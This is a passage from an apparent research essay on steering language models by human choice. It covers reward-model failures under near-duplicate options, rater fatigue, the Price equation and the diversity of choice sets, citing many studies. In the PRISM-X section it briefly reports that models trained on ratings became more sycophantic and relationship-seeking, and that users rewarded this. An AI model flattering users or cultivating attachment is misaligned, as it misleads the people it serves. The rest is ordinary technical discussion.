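Adding an option can also change the apparent preference between two others. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an example about guessing a person's favourite pet. Suppose half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. When they choose between "dog" and "cat", they split evenly. If "feline" is added, the dog lovers still choose "dog", but the cat lovers split evenly between "cat" and "feline". "Dog" then gets twice as many choices as "cat", even though people's preferences haven't changed.

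The Plackett–Luce model cannot represent this because it assumes that the ratio between how often people choose each of two options stays the same whatever else is on offer, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. A reward model trained under that assumption on the second set of choices would represent people as liking dogs twice as much as cats.

Xu and colleagues showed that this can reverse what a reward model learns. They used answers to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 usually gave a concise answer and GPT-4 a more informative one. Another copy of GPT-4 stood in for the human raters and was told to prefer a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70%. When each of 800 training questions came with one answer of each type, the reward model picked the preferred type in about 70% of tests. When each came with one concise and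 three informative answers, its accuracy fell below 50%, and it tended to score the concise answers higher.

This happens because the concise answer gets 30% of the choices, while the three informative answers split the other 70% and get about 23% each. From the ratio of 30 to 23, the reward model predicts that people would choose the concise answer over a single informative one 56% of the time, although 70% prefer informative answers. When one answer among *K* is different and the rest are nearly identical, the result reverses if the minority who prefer the different answer is larger than 1/*K*.

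Xu and colleagues also proved that this can happen without planted near-duplicates, when a language model produces one style more often than another and people care only about the style. The more common style then needs more than majority support to survive training. If the model writes three quarters of its answers in one style and people choose the best of four, the paper's formula gives a threshold of 64%. With less support than that and enough data, the trained model stops using the style completely. When people choose between two answers, the threshold is exactly half.

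Xu and colleagues suggest that developers could turn a choice among several answers into pairs, though they warn that this may have flaws of its own. In their example, it wouldn't help if every pair counted equally. Each choice of the concise answer produces three wins over informative ones, while each choice of an informative answer produces only one win over the concise one. The concise style still wins by 90 to 70 for every hundred choices, even though 70 of those choices are for informative answers. Full rankings avoid the error in this example because a rater who wants information puts all three informative answers above the concise one. So InstructGPT's rankings were less prone to this error than asking for the best of four, and they also gave more information.

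Breeding is particularly prone to this problem because it deliberately produces near-duplicates. Suppose 14 of 15 variants share a manner that 90% of users prefer, and the other variant has a manner that appeals to the remaining 10%. Each of the 14 gets about 6% of the votes, so the other variant wins with 10%. This didn't matter on Picbreeder, because one person chose the parents. It could matter a great deal to a company that offers its users several similar models and keeps the most popular.

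Pair ratings can go wrong in a related way once training covers more than two options. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes a test with artificial preferences in which a majority prefers option B to option R. A model trained by RLHF on those two options almost always produced B. When the data also included a third option, G, the trained model almost always produced R. This can happen if, for example, 60% of people rank the options B, R, G and the other 40% rank them R, G, B. B beats both R and G by 60 to 40, but R beats G by 100 to 0. If raters compare every pair equally often, R wins 70% of its comparisons and B only 60%, so a Bradley–Terry model gives R the higher score.

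The same work tested an alternative called a maximal lottery, which selects an option, or a random mixture of options, that no other would beat in a majority vote. It chose B whether or not G was included. None of these experiments had human choosers, so they show how training can fail to reflect stable preferences but don't measure how often seeing an extra option changes people's minds.

### Judging a whole variant

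Robotics researchers worked on preferences between whole behaviours well before anyone applied the idea to chatbots. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) proposed a method with robot swarms in mind. An expert can recognise when a swarm behaves well, but often can't write a reward for each robot or demonstrate what it should do. The expert instead watches one complete run at a time and judges only whether it is better than the best run so far. Each judgement compares two whole behaviours, so it gives at most one bit of information.

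The program describes a run by the share of time the robot spends in each of its recurring combinations of sensor readings and movements. It looks for a weighting of these shares that fits all the expert's answers so far. Many weightings usually fit, so to choose the next behaviour to show, the program takes each candidate run and estimates how good the better of that run and the current best would be, averaged over the possible weightings. It shows the run with the highest average. This favours runs that might be an improvement and avoids asking the expert about runs that would provide little information.

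Akrour and colleagues tested the method on two small simulated problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and choosing drug doses for a cancer patient. A neural network with 37 adjustable weights controlled the car, and one with 397 chose the doses. On both problems, the method matched a rival that had started with an expert's demonstration after about 15 comparisons. An evolutionary algorithm that built no model of the expert's preferences performed much worse over the same number of runs.

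That result favours Takagi's "analytical" approach, which learns a model of taste, over using each choice only to decide what to try next. The evidence is limited because a formula stood in for the expert and both tasks had a clear measure of success. In the cancer problem, the simulated expert preferred the run with the lowest sum of tumour size and toxicity after twelve months, whereas people have no such formula for judging a chatbot.

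Their earlier attempts to learn which network weights the expert preferred had not worked, because a tiny change in the weights can transform what a robot does. The program had to learn which behaviour the expert preferred instead. This is harder for developers of language models, because a short list of sensor readings can describe a simple robot's run, but no comparable list covers what a chatbot may do for millions of users.

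How reliably a person can judge a variant depends on the runs they see. The review *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method that compares two control programs by running both from the same starting state, since one could otherwise win because it had an easier start. Conversations with two chatbots soon diverge even from the same start, because each reply changes what the person writes next.

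A longer trial can reveal qualities that no single answer shows. Two answers may each be reasonable but contradict each other. A model may give the same reassurance every day for a week, drop an instruction after ten messages, or have a manner that is charming at first but later becomes irritating. Raters who see one answer at a time cannot notice any of this, however many answers they rate. Lambert writes that even in data from longer conversations, raters normally judge only the final reply.

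A drawback of choosing among variants is that nobody knows what decided the choice. If a tester gives two variants the same 50 requests and then picks one variant, the choice carries at most one bit of information. Rating the 50 pairs of answers separately could yield 50 bits if every rating were correct, or about 17 if the odds of each being correct were 5 to 1, and each rating would apply to particular answers. A developer can add up ratings of answers to compare two models, as Arena does, but can't work out from a choice between models how the tester judged each answer.

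Akrour and colleagues saw the same difficulty with robots, where an expert may like or dislike a whole run because of a fragment of it. They proposed future work on learning preferences about fragments. Asking people for their reasons is another remedy. PRISM's participants rated statements such as "I chose this response because it was well-written". Their ratings clustered near the top of the scale and were only weakly related to what the same people had earlier said mattered to them, so stated reasons are an uncertain guide to why people chose a response.

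A developer who only needs to decide which variant to keep can copy the winner without knowing why it won, just as Picbreeder's users copied networks they didn't understand. But if the choice is used to train another model, the developer must know why the variant won in order to reinforce the right behaviour. Choices between whole variants are therefore better suited to picking a parent for the next variants or approving a release than to replacing the data used to train a reward model.

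### Experiments on language models

The closest thing to a direct comparison is *PRISM-X*, a follow-up to PRISM for which Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited the original participants back after two years. Of these, 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each tried four models without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and another received a description of the participant in its instructions. The researchers had trained the other two on the PRISM ratings, one on everyone's ratings together and one with an added component for each person's taste.

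Participants wrote an opening message, saw four models' answers side by side and chose the one they preferred. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, and ranked and scored the whole conversations. They did this four times on different subjects, one of which, emotional wellbeing, was not in the original study. The researchers recorded the opening choice separately because it was the last point at which all the models answered the same message. After that, participants could give some models more attention than others.

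People preferred both models trained on ratings to the other two, and the personal component added little. Those ratings had concerned single answers of about 50 words, but they still produced models that people liked better after a full conversation, so judgments of short answers capture a good part of what people want from a longer exchange. Training also made the models more sycophantic and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. Kirk and colleagues found that people rewarded these traits in the whole-conversation judgments too, so a few minutes of conversation evidently did not put them off.

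*PRISM-X*, however, compares models rather than ways of collecting feedback. The researchers did not train one model on the opening choices and another on the verdicts about whole conversations. Because the same people made both judgments, the study's design does allow a simpler check: counting how often a participant's favourite opening answer came from the model they later ranked first. Frequent disagreement would suggest that the conversation had added information, although some of it would be noise.

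Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *Elo-Evolve*, compared two forms of feedback in training, but with a language model as the judge. They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on absolute scores and others on wins and losses against rival models' answers. AlpacaEval 2.0 is an automatic test of how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's. The copy trained on scores reached 49.0% on this test after 500 steps. Copies that faced a single larger or newer rival throughout reached 46.5% to 51.2%, and a copy whose rivals changed as it improved also reached 51.2%.

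Zhao and colleagues describe this as a clear advantage for pairwise training, but the numbers are closer to a draw. The format was also not the only difference between the two kinds of training. The scores came from a different judging model than the wins and losses, and only the pairwise training gave no reward to answers more than 300 words longer than the rival's. Even without these differences, the experiment would only compare judging pairs of answers with scoring answers, and wouldn't show how either compares with choosing among whole variants.

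None of these studies compares language models produced by pair ratings with those produced by choices among variants, using equal human effort for each. Such experiments appear to be scarce. The November 2026 version of Lambert's textbook still lists whether pairwise preferences capture what people want as an open question. A fair trial would have to change one feature at a time. Starting from the same model, one group could rate pairs of answers, another could pick the best of four answers, and a third could talk to two variants at length and choose between them. Each group would get the same number of hours, and people who had taken no part in the training would judge the resulting models over several weeks of use.

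## How fatigue limits what people can evaluate

Every way of steering by human choice uses up people's attention. Users who breed pictures or melodies often stop because they are tired, whether or not they have found what they wanted. Researchers call this user fatigue, a loss of attention, consistency or willingness that limits how many variants one person can judge. In 2001, Takagi called it the biggest remaining problem in interactive evolution, and Pei and Takagi still treated it as the main one in *Research Progress Survey on Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (2018). Fatigue is worse with language models because a long answer takes minutes to read.

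### Short sessions and small populations

Takagi had already stated the usual maximum of 10 or 20 generations per user in 1998, as a rule of practice and not as an experimental result. Picbreeder's records are roughly consistent with it, since half of the published pictures took 11 generations or fewer in their final session. The limit matters less because evolutionary search tends to improve fastest in its first generations and users do not need an exact match.

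Fatigue also keeps populations small, often at 10 or 20 candidates. For pictures, the limit is how many fit on the screen. Sounds and films have to play one after another, so the limit is how many the user can remember. Someone rating the twelfth melody must compare it with their memory of the earlier ones, which is slower and more tiring than looking from one picture to the next. Takagi notes that large or detailed pictures cause the same difficulty if only a few fit on the screen.

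Researchers tried to ease this burden in experiments on processed speech. A button that replayed the best sound so far helped users significantly, because they no longer had to remember it. Playing the next sound automatically after each rating worked better than offering 20 buttons, although the buttons let users compare sounds in any order. People can't reliably tell a 62 from a 63 on a 100-level scale, and a scale of five or seven levels tired them significantly less. In simulations, the coarser scale slowed the search noticeably only after tens or hundreds of generations, long after a real user would have stopped.

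People's standards also shift during a session, and would do so even without fatigue, because people judge each candidate against the current alternatives. The same picture may get a high score in the third generation and a low one in the fifteenth.

There is less direct evidence that people's attention flags. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization of Software Architectures* (2024), people who evolved software designs spent less time on each evaluation as the session went on. On a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 8 (completely agree), their average agreement was 5.13 that they had paid more attention at the beginning, but only 3.44 that the session was too long. They had also become more familiar with the designs, so they may have sped up partly because they were more skilled.

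### Pooling votes

If one person can't judge enough variants, many people could share the work. The Living Image Project, a website that preceded Picbreeder, tried this from September 2006 to November 2007. It displayed 100 images, let each visitor cast up to 25 votes a day, and bred the next generation from the images with the most votes. The project took 8,346 votes to produce 25 generations, though one person choosing alone on Picbreeder could have produced that many generations in a single long session.

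Each generation used about 334 votes, and the site received about 20 a day, fewer than it allowed a single visitor to cast. By generation 24, the site's creator was waiting for about a thousand votes before breeding the next generation, and wondered in *Living Image* (2007) whether the images had become permanently "stuck" at their current complexity.

Even 300 votes provide little information about 100 images, because each image gets only three on average. If every visitor had clicked at random, about one of the images would still have received eight or more votes. Waiting for more votes makes the winners more reliable but slows the search.

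More votes do not help when voters want different things. Suppose half prefer dark images and half prefer light ones. The winners include both kinds, so their offspring are on average no darker or lighter than before. Either group voting alone would have got the images it wanted within a few generations. Voters who all want a recognisable object have a similar problem if one sees the beginnings of a fish where another sees a face, because, as Secretan and colleagues point out, they have no way to coordinate their choices. Picbreeder avoided this conflict through branching.

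Pooling ratings can be fast if each generation needs fewer of them. In DarwinTunes, an online experiment in breeding music, listeners rated short loops from one to five. After every 20 rated loops, the program bred from the best ten and dropped the rest. Inside Science reported 2,513 generations from 85,533 ratings by 6,931 listeners, or 34 ratings per generation, about a tenth of what Living Image used. But the program created 50,480 loops, so each received an average of 1.7 ratings, and one listener's rating decided whether many of them were kept.

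### Asking for fewer judgments

Some remedies make each judgment easier. In a knockout tournament, the user compares only two candidates at a time, and finding a winner among *n* takes *n* − 1 comparisons. *Paired Comparisons-based Interactive Differential Evolution* (2009) also proposes comparing pairs, as this is much less tiring than comparing all the candidates. When researchers tried tournaments for fitting hearing aids, users needed about as many generations as with ordinary ratings but found the comparisons easier. But according to Takagi, only the winner's place is reliable, since a good candidate may lose to the eventual winner in the first round.

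In *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets*, Quiroz, Louis and colleagues reduced the number of decisions the user makes. Their program keeps a population of 100 but shows the user only nine candidates, and the user picks a favourite. The program then scores the whole population by similarity to that favourite and breeds from the high scorers. It can collect a new favourite every generation, or only every second, fifth, tenth or twentieth, and it uses the last one in between.

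They tested this on Onemax, a standard toy problem in which each candidate is a string of 100 ones and zeros and the best possible string is all ones. If the favourite is *b*, the score of a string *i* is

score(*i*) = 100 − *h*(*b*, *i*),

where *h* is the number of positions in which the two strings differ. A second program played the user and always picked the string with the most ones among the nine. Random strings have 50 ones on average. After 20 picks, one in each generation, the best string had an average of 70 ones when the program displayed its nine highest scorers. An ordinary interactive search did about as well, but its simulated user had to rate all ten members of a small population in each of 20 generations. Twenty picks had therefore replaced 200 ratings, a tenfold saving.

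Replacing 200 separate judgments with 20 picks reduces the number of decisions much more than the number of candidates a user has to look at. If each pick is from nine candidates, the user still looks at 180, only a tenth fewer than 200. That matters little for pictures, but when each candidate is a long text, most of the work is reading, so nearly all the saving disappears.

Asking less often is a more promising way to reduce the user's effort. When the program asked only every fifth generation, the best strings reached 75 to 77 ones. The stated stopping rule was still 20 picks, so the improvement came from extra computing between picks. A user content with 70 ones could presumably have stopped sooner. But the gain depended on a consistent user. When Quiroz and colleagues added large random errors to the simulated judgments, with a standard deviation of five ones, results fell to between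 about 60 and 65 regardless of how often the program asked. The University of Illinois' *Active Interactive Genetic Algorithms*, which describes a related method, also states that inconsistent users cancel the benefit of fewer evaluations.

The method also assumes that candidates with similar codes are similarly good. This is only partly true even on Onemax. If the favourite has 50 ones, a perfect string differs from it in 50 places and gets a low score. The assumption is much less reliable for neural networks, since Akrour and colleagues found that a tiny change in the weights can transform what a robot does. Developers of language models would have to measure similarity of behaviour instead, and a variant could resemble the favourite on every measured behaviour but have a fault that nobody measured.

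The simulated user could not get tired, so the experiment measured how many decisions the search needed, not how people felt or performed while making them. Takagi's survey describes a method that looked promising in simulation, displaying candidates in order of their predicted scores, but tests with people showed no significant reduction in fatigue. In *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, a program that predicted the user's scores with four simple rules saved about half of the human effort. Four machine-learning methods did less well on test data from users because people scored so differently.

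### A reading budget for language models

Suppose a person chooses among 15 variants of a language model in each generation, the same number as on Picbreeder, and reads one 500-word answer from each. At 240 words a minute, a normal speed for silent reading, the 7,500 words take about 31 minutes. Twenty generations take 10.4 hours, not counting time to think or check facts. By the end, the person has read 150,000 words but has seen only one answer from each of the 300 variants.

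The memory problem also recurs, because the reader finishes the last answer about 29 minutes after the first. Rereading the best answer so far beside each new one would solve this, but would nearly double the time to 58 minutes per generation.

The same 10.4 hours could buy other kinds of evidence:

| What the person compares | Choices made | Variants seen | Answers read per variant |
|---|---|---|---|
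| 15 variants, one answer each | 20 | 300 | 1 |
| 2 variants, ten answers each | 15 | 30 | 10 |
| 2 answers from the same model | 150 | 1 | 300 |

Rating pairs yields far more information for training in the same amount of time. If people prefer the best option to any other at odds of 5 to 1, a pair gives about 0.35 bits of information and a choice among fifteen gives about 0.27. So 150 pairs give about 52 bits, while 20 choices among fifteen give about 5. The pairs can also cover 150 different prompts. Choosing among variants gives less information, but it lets the person explore 300 of them and decide at once which ones to breed.

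Recorded working times suggest that the budget is realistic. A pair of 500-word answers takes just over four minutes to read. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) told its annotators to expect two to five minutes per item when rating model responses. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), crowdworkers who marked errors in generated text took an average of 129 seconds per output. Annotators in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared 60 pairs of stories, and the median time per pair was 108 seconds for the fastest annotator and 418 for the slowest. At those speeds, all 60 pairs would take about two to seven hours. In *F-Actor* (2026), a study of spoken dialogue models, ratings took less than a minute each on average, but each annotator still needed an average of 56 minutes for 60 samples.

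AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, take much more time to evaluate. If 15 agents each work for two hours and a person watches every run, one generation takes 30 hours and twenty generations take 600, or fifteen 40-hour weeks. People can save time by judging only the finished work, but then they miss what the agent did along the way.

Even judging finished work is slow. In *GDPval* (2025), experts compared reports and other deliverables from their own occupations without knowing who or what had made them. Each comparison took over an hour on average. At one hour each, a knockout tournament among 15 variants would take 14 hours, and twenty generations of such tournaments would take seven working weeks, with each variant tested on a single task. Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, about as often as InstructGPT's labellers had on much shorter answers. The *GDPval*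 tasks were harder, so the hour may well have been necessary.

### Tired judges and unsure ones

Recent studies disagree on how much people's judgments worsen as they work. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators labelled the sentiment of texts in several batches. The average number of times they gave the same label in a row rose from 1.4 to 1.5 at first to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches. The trend was clear for two of the three, and agreement fell most steeply in the batches where their long runs became more common. The annotators seem to have begun labelling with less thought, but a study of three people labelling sentiment is weak evidence about how fatigue affects people comparing long answers.

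By contrast, in the story comparison in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, four of the seven annotators reported no fatigue after 60 pairs, and their pace stayed steady. Of the three who felt tired, one said fatigue would have changed their annotations and two said "maybe". Agreement was still low, and the annotators' comments suggest that they valued different things in a story. They agreed when one story was clearly better.

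Even after a rest, people don't always repeat their own judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. If the two judgments were independent and ties are ignored, people who choose their usual favourite 80% of the time would match their earlier choices at this rate. The researchers tested their models only on choices marked "much better" because those marked "slightly better" were too unstable.

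Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many preference judgments are unstable because the person had no preference to report. In the PRISM data, they found pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person, and counted scores at least 15 points apart out of 100 as conflicting. The median annotator gave conflicting scores to 56% of their pairs. Only 20% of all 683 pairs conflicted, so the higher figure probably comes from people who had few pairs each. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

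Inattention can't explain all of the conflicts, because they persisted among people who passed attention checks. Shorter sessions and regular breaks may keep people alert, but an alert person can still have no opinion about a greeting. Someone choosing among fifteen nearly identical variants would often have no preference either.

### Millions of users

A company with millions of users can spread the work so widely that nobody has to judge more than a few answers. It can also average out random errors. If each person picks the better of two answers five times out of six, the majority in a group of 11 will pick it 99.5% of the time, provided their errors are independent. For variants whose merits are obvious in ordinary use, this largely removes the limit that Takagi described.

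Adding users does not make any of them look more carefully. Suppose a million people each spend ten seconds comparing two answers. Together they spend almost 2,800 hours, yet none of them will find an error that takes five minutes to check. A hundred reviewers working 28 hours each would spend about the same total time and could find it. More users do make it more likely that someone will encounter a rare fault, but that person still has to recognise it.

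Collecting more votes also doesn't cancel errors that people share. Ghafouri and colleagues examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. Annotators who were more consistent than the median gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale than less consistent annotators. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This shows that inconsistent ratings can be skewed in one direction, and that adding more ratings of the same kind would preserve the skew, though it doesn't prove that the consistent annotators were right.

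Some users examine a model more closely than any paid rater would. A programmer who relies on a variant for a week tries it on real tasks and suffers from its mistakes. The programmer's vote is much stronger evidence than a click after two seconds, but a simple tally counts them equally. A company that selects variants by popularity would therefore need to record how long each person used a variant and whether they could check its work.

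## Choices reveal only what the variants differ in

Users cannot express a preference about something that is the same in every variant, however many of them vote. If all the models on offer invent sources, users will end up with a model that invents sources, even if they all hate that behavior. The Price equation, which George Price derived around 1970 to describe selection of any kind, expresses this limit mathematically.

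### The Price equation

Let *w* be a variant's reproductive success, meaning the number of copies or descendants it has in the next generation. Let *z* be the amount of some trait it has, such as the average length of its answers. A bar over a letter marks the average over all variants. Selection changes the average of the trait by

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) / w̄.

The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is the average of *w* × *z* minus the average of *w* times the average of *z*. It is positive if variants with more of the trait tend to have more descendants, and negative if they tend to have fewer.

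*Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) derives this by counting. If a variant makes up a share *q* of the population, its descendants make up *qw*/w̄ of the next generation. Multiplying each variant's change in share by its trait value and summing over the variants gives the right-hand side of the equation.

Suppose a company makes eight copies of four variants in proportion to users' votes:

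| Variant | Copies made | Words per answer | Arithmetic errors per 100 answers | Invented sources per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 300 | 4 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 200 | 2 | 10 |
| C | 2 | 100 | 6 | 10 |
| D | 0 | 200 | 4 | 10 |
| Average before | 2 | 200 | 4 | 10 |
| Covariance with copies | – | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Average after | – | 225 | 4 | 10 |

For answer length, the average of *w* × *z* is 450 and the product of the averages is 2 × 200 = 400, so the covariance is 50. Dividing by the average success of 2 gives an increase of 25 words.

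All four variants invent sources equally often, so the covariance between that rate and success is zero, and it would stay zero even if every user voted for the same variant. The variants do differ in arithmetic errors, but the average number of errors stays the same because errors happen to be unrelated to success in this example. Variation is therefore necessary for selection but not sufficient. A change in a trait also doesn't prove that users wanted it, since a trait can spread because it occurs alongside one they like.

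Also, even the strictest choice changes a trait's average very little if the variants barely differ in that trait. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so selection can shift the average by at most SD(*z*) × SD(*w*)/w̄. When one of fifteen variants becomes the only parent, as often happened on Picbreeder, this limit is √14, or about 3.7, standard deviations of the trait.

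The full equation has a second term, E(*w*Δ*z*)/w̄, for changes between parents and their descendants. If the company retrained all eight copies and halved their rate of invented sources, the average would fall from ten to five, and this term would account for the whole improvement. Developers can remove a fault that all the variants share, but users cannot remove it by choosing among them.

*Evolution of Music by Public Choice* (2012) applied the equation to DarwinTunes, the online experiment in which listeners bred music by rating it. The music improved quickly and then stalled, mostly because offspring resembled their parents less closely. Changes during copying can also produce a trend without selection. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* gives the example of songs that become simpler over many decades. Listeners may have favoured simple songs, but singers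 may also have simplified them while passing them on.

Frank accepts that the equation is an identity, true of any population by definition. It cannot predict change over several generations by itself, because that also requires knowing how people will vote in each round. It is useful here for ruling things out, since selection has no effect when the covariance is zero, whatever the pattern of votes.

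### Ways of making variants

Whether selection can act on a trait depends on how developers make the variants.

| Method | What it varies | What it usually leaves constant |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes to weights | Many behaviours at once, unpredictably | Behaviours that small changes rarely reach |
| Separate training runs | Whatever the developer changes, plus chance | Any data, raters and starting model that the runs share |
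| Different reward weightings | The balance among measured goals | Anything that none of the rewards measures |
| Merged models | The mix of the parents' traits | Most traits that all the parents share |
| Prompts and personas | Style, role and emphasis | The weights, and so most knowledge and ability |

Random changes to a model's weights are the closest equivalent to Picbreeder's mutations. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise to the weights of models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. More of these changes improved performance on a given task when the model was larger. They also tested 500 random variants on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, chemistry and story writing. Most were specialists, and those that improved most on one task tended to get worse at others. Specialisation also increased with model size, so random changes to a large model give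 people more to choose between.

Random variants of a model may differ mainly in which words they favour. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) left the weights unchanged and gave each variant a fixed random bias for or against every word or word fragment it could write. They kept the variants that did best on a small test and had them vote on each answer. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% when they used the same number of variants but changed the weights instead. They do not rule out deeper differences between variants.

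Random changes also fail to produce some behaviours. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a search that tried 300 random changes at several noise levels on each of 18 models. The search found improved variants of 12 models on school mathematics problems, but it found no improved variants of any model for the three behaviours that only a narrow range of weights can produce. People choosing among those variants could not have selected for these three behaviours.

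Developers can control how the variants differ by training them on different mixtures of rewards, for example with more emphasis on helpfulness in one and on harmlessness in another. *EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a method called rewarded soups that takes less compute. It trains one model per reward and then blends their weights in different proportions. With either method, people choose a balance among goals that somebody has already thought to measure.

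Prompting is the easiest way to make variants, since one model can be given any number of personas. But *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that personas were better at changing a model's average style than at reproducing the differences among people answering the same question. People who choose among fifteen personas may therefore be choosing mostly between tones.

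### Evolving a varied set of aligned models

*EvoPref* is a current example of breeding language models for variety. Guo and colleagues kept a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fixed and evolved 32 adapters, small sets of extra weights that change its behaviour. In each of 50 generations, the model answered the same 256 prompts with each adapter. A reward model scored the answers for helpfulness, a safety classifier scored them for harmlessness, and a fixed set of 100 questions measured honesty.

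The algorithm compared adapters on each of the three scores separately. It favoured adapters that no other adapter beat on one score without losing on another, and among those it preferred the ones least like the rest. It made new adapters by adding random noise to a parent, and 30% of the time it also blended in an adapter from an archive. The archive divided the possible combinations of scores into 1,000 cells and kept the best adapter found for each. At the end, it held 187 adapters on average.

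Guo and colleagues compared *EvoPref* with ORPO, a standard method that trains a single model on pair ratings, using the same amount of computing for both. They sorted prompts into 50 groups and counted a group as covered if accuracy on it was above 60%. *EvoPref* covered 82.5% of the groups and ORPO 70.0%. The share of prompts with near-identical, formulaic answers was 11.0% with *EvoPref* and 20.6% with ORPO. General quality was about equal, at 75.5% and 75.0% on a standard test.

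The variety depended on protecting unusual adapters. Coverage fell to 71.2% without the archive and to 70.0%, no better than ORPO, without the preference for adapters unlike the rest. In Picbreeder, too, unpopular pictures were worth keeping as parents.

No person chose among these adapters during the search, so the experiment shows how to make a varied set of choices but not how people would choose from it. The adapters also share a base model and three automatic judges. If the safety classifier misses some kind of harm, the search does not directly select against that harm in any of them.

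### People differ more than the models' answers

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) measured how much variety people want and how much models offer in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 20 everyday requests, participants chose among four answers. One was a Llama model's default answer. The researchers had prepared the other three, two expressing opposite values and one taking a balanced position between them.

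Zhang and colleagues concentrated on two dimensions from international surveys of values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy. In every country, substantial numbers of people preferred each combination of these values. When 21 leading models answered the same requests in English, nearly all of their average scores were on the secular, self-expressive side. Only 41% of participants scored within the models' range.

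Some of the spread among participants must be noise, because each score averaged only a handful of choices. With seven choices per dimension, a person choosing at random among the three prepared answers would typically score about 0.15 away from the middle of the 0-to-1 scale. But noise in the human scores cannot explain why all 21 models leaned the same way.

Asking one model for several answers did not solve the problem. Only 15% of sets of four separately sampled answers included one with traditional values, and only 30% included one with survival values. Making the sampling more random did not consistently help. When Zhang and colleagues asked the model to write four answers at once that would "represent diverse values", without naming any values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%.

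They also tested what a model could learn from each kind of choice set, using prompts from the PRISM dataset. A GPT-4o judge picked the answers closest to a given value, and the researchers trained Llama models on those choices. They then compared the trained models with the originals on how well each expressed the value. With separately sampled answers, even from 21 different models, the trained models won about as often as chance. With deliberately varied answers from one model, they won about 70% to 90% of comparisons. This shows that the choice of answers to present can matter more than the number of models that wrote them. An artificial judge both made the choices and scored the results, so the test does not show how satisfied people would be. The researchers then used deliberately varied answers to collect more than 233,000 comparisons from 3,603 people, published as the Community Alignment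 dataset.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found a similar lack of variety in answers to creative and other open-ended requests. They studied more than 70 models and measured the similarity of their answers on a scale where 1 means practically the same meaning. Answers from the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

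Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that these numbers are hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which would be low in any case. Even when two answers to the same request express different ideas, their similarity is typically about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. Pairs in Jiang and colleagues' data still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remained. Nobody has collected a reliable set of human answers to the same requests, so we don't know whether people's answers would be less alike.

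The concentration of models' answers on a few ideas matters to someone assembling a choice set, even if people's answers are just as concentrated. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. Four answers drawn at random from that collection would all use the river comparison about 42% of the time (0.805⁴). Prompts asking for originality made the wording more varied and the most common idea less dominant, but did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas.

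### Who controls the choice set

Whoever decides which variants people see can steer the result without tampering with the votes. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a person who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit, but may choose only between an apple and a banana. Even if the person chooses freely and the choice is counted accurately, the record will never show that they wanted a mamey. Likewise, a company that profits from long conversations could offer only variants that end every answer with a question. Users would then decide the tone and length of the answers, but they could not vote out the closing questions.

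A company can decide which variant wins by controlling the order of votes. Suppose a third of users rank three variants A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If the company wants C to win, it can first hold a vote between A and B, which A wins, and then one between A and C, which C wins. If it wants A to win, it can start with B against C, which B wins, and then put A against B. It can also add near-duplicates of a rival variant to split that rival's votes.

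Most control over how the variants differ is less deliberate. Zhang and colleagues had to decide which dimensions of value to vary in their survey, and Guo and colleagues had to decide which three goals to score. If a model is asked for "diverse values", its output determines which values vary. A more varied choice set reduces this control but doesn't eliminate it, because the choice of which differences matter still has to be made.

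Outsiders cannot tell from vote totals whether a company steered the result through its choice of variants. They would need to know which variants the company made, which it withheld and why. Picbreeder users could breed a missing picture themselves and publish it for others, but users of a company's closed model cannot add a missing variant unless the company lets them propose one.

### The cost of wider variation

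Making variants more different gives people a more meaningful choice but also exposes them to worse variants. Suppose the quality of variants follows a bell curve centred on the current model, and users always pick the best of four. The winner will be better than the current model by 1.03 standard deviations on average, so doubling the spread doubles the average gain.

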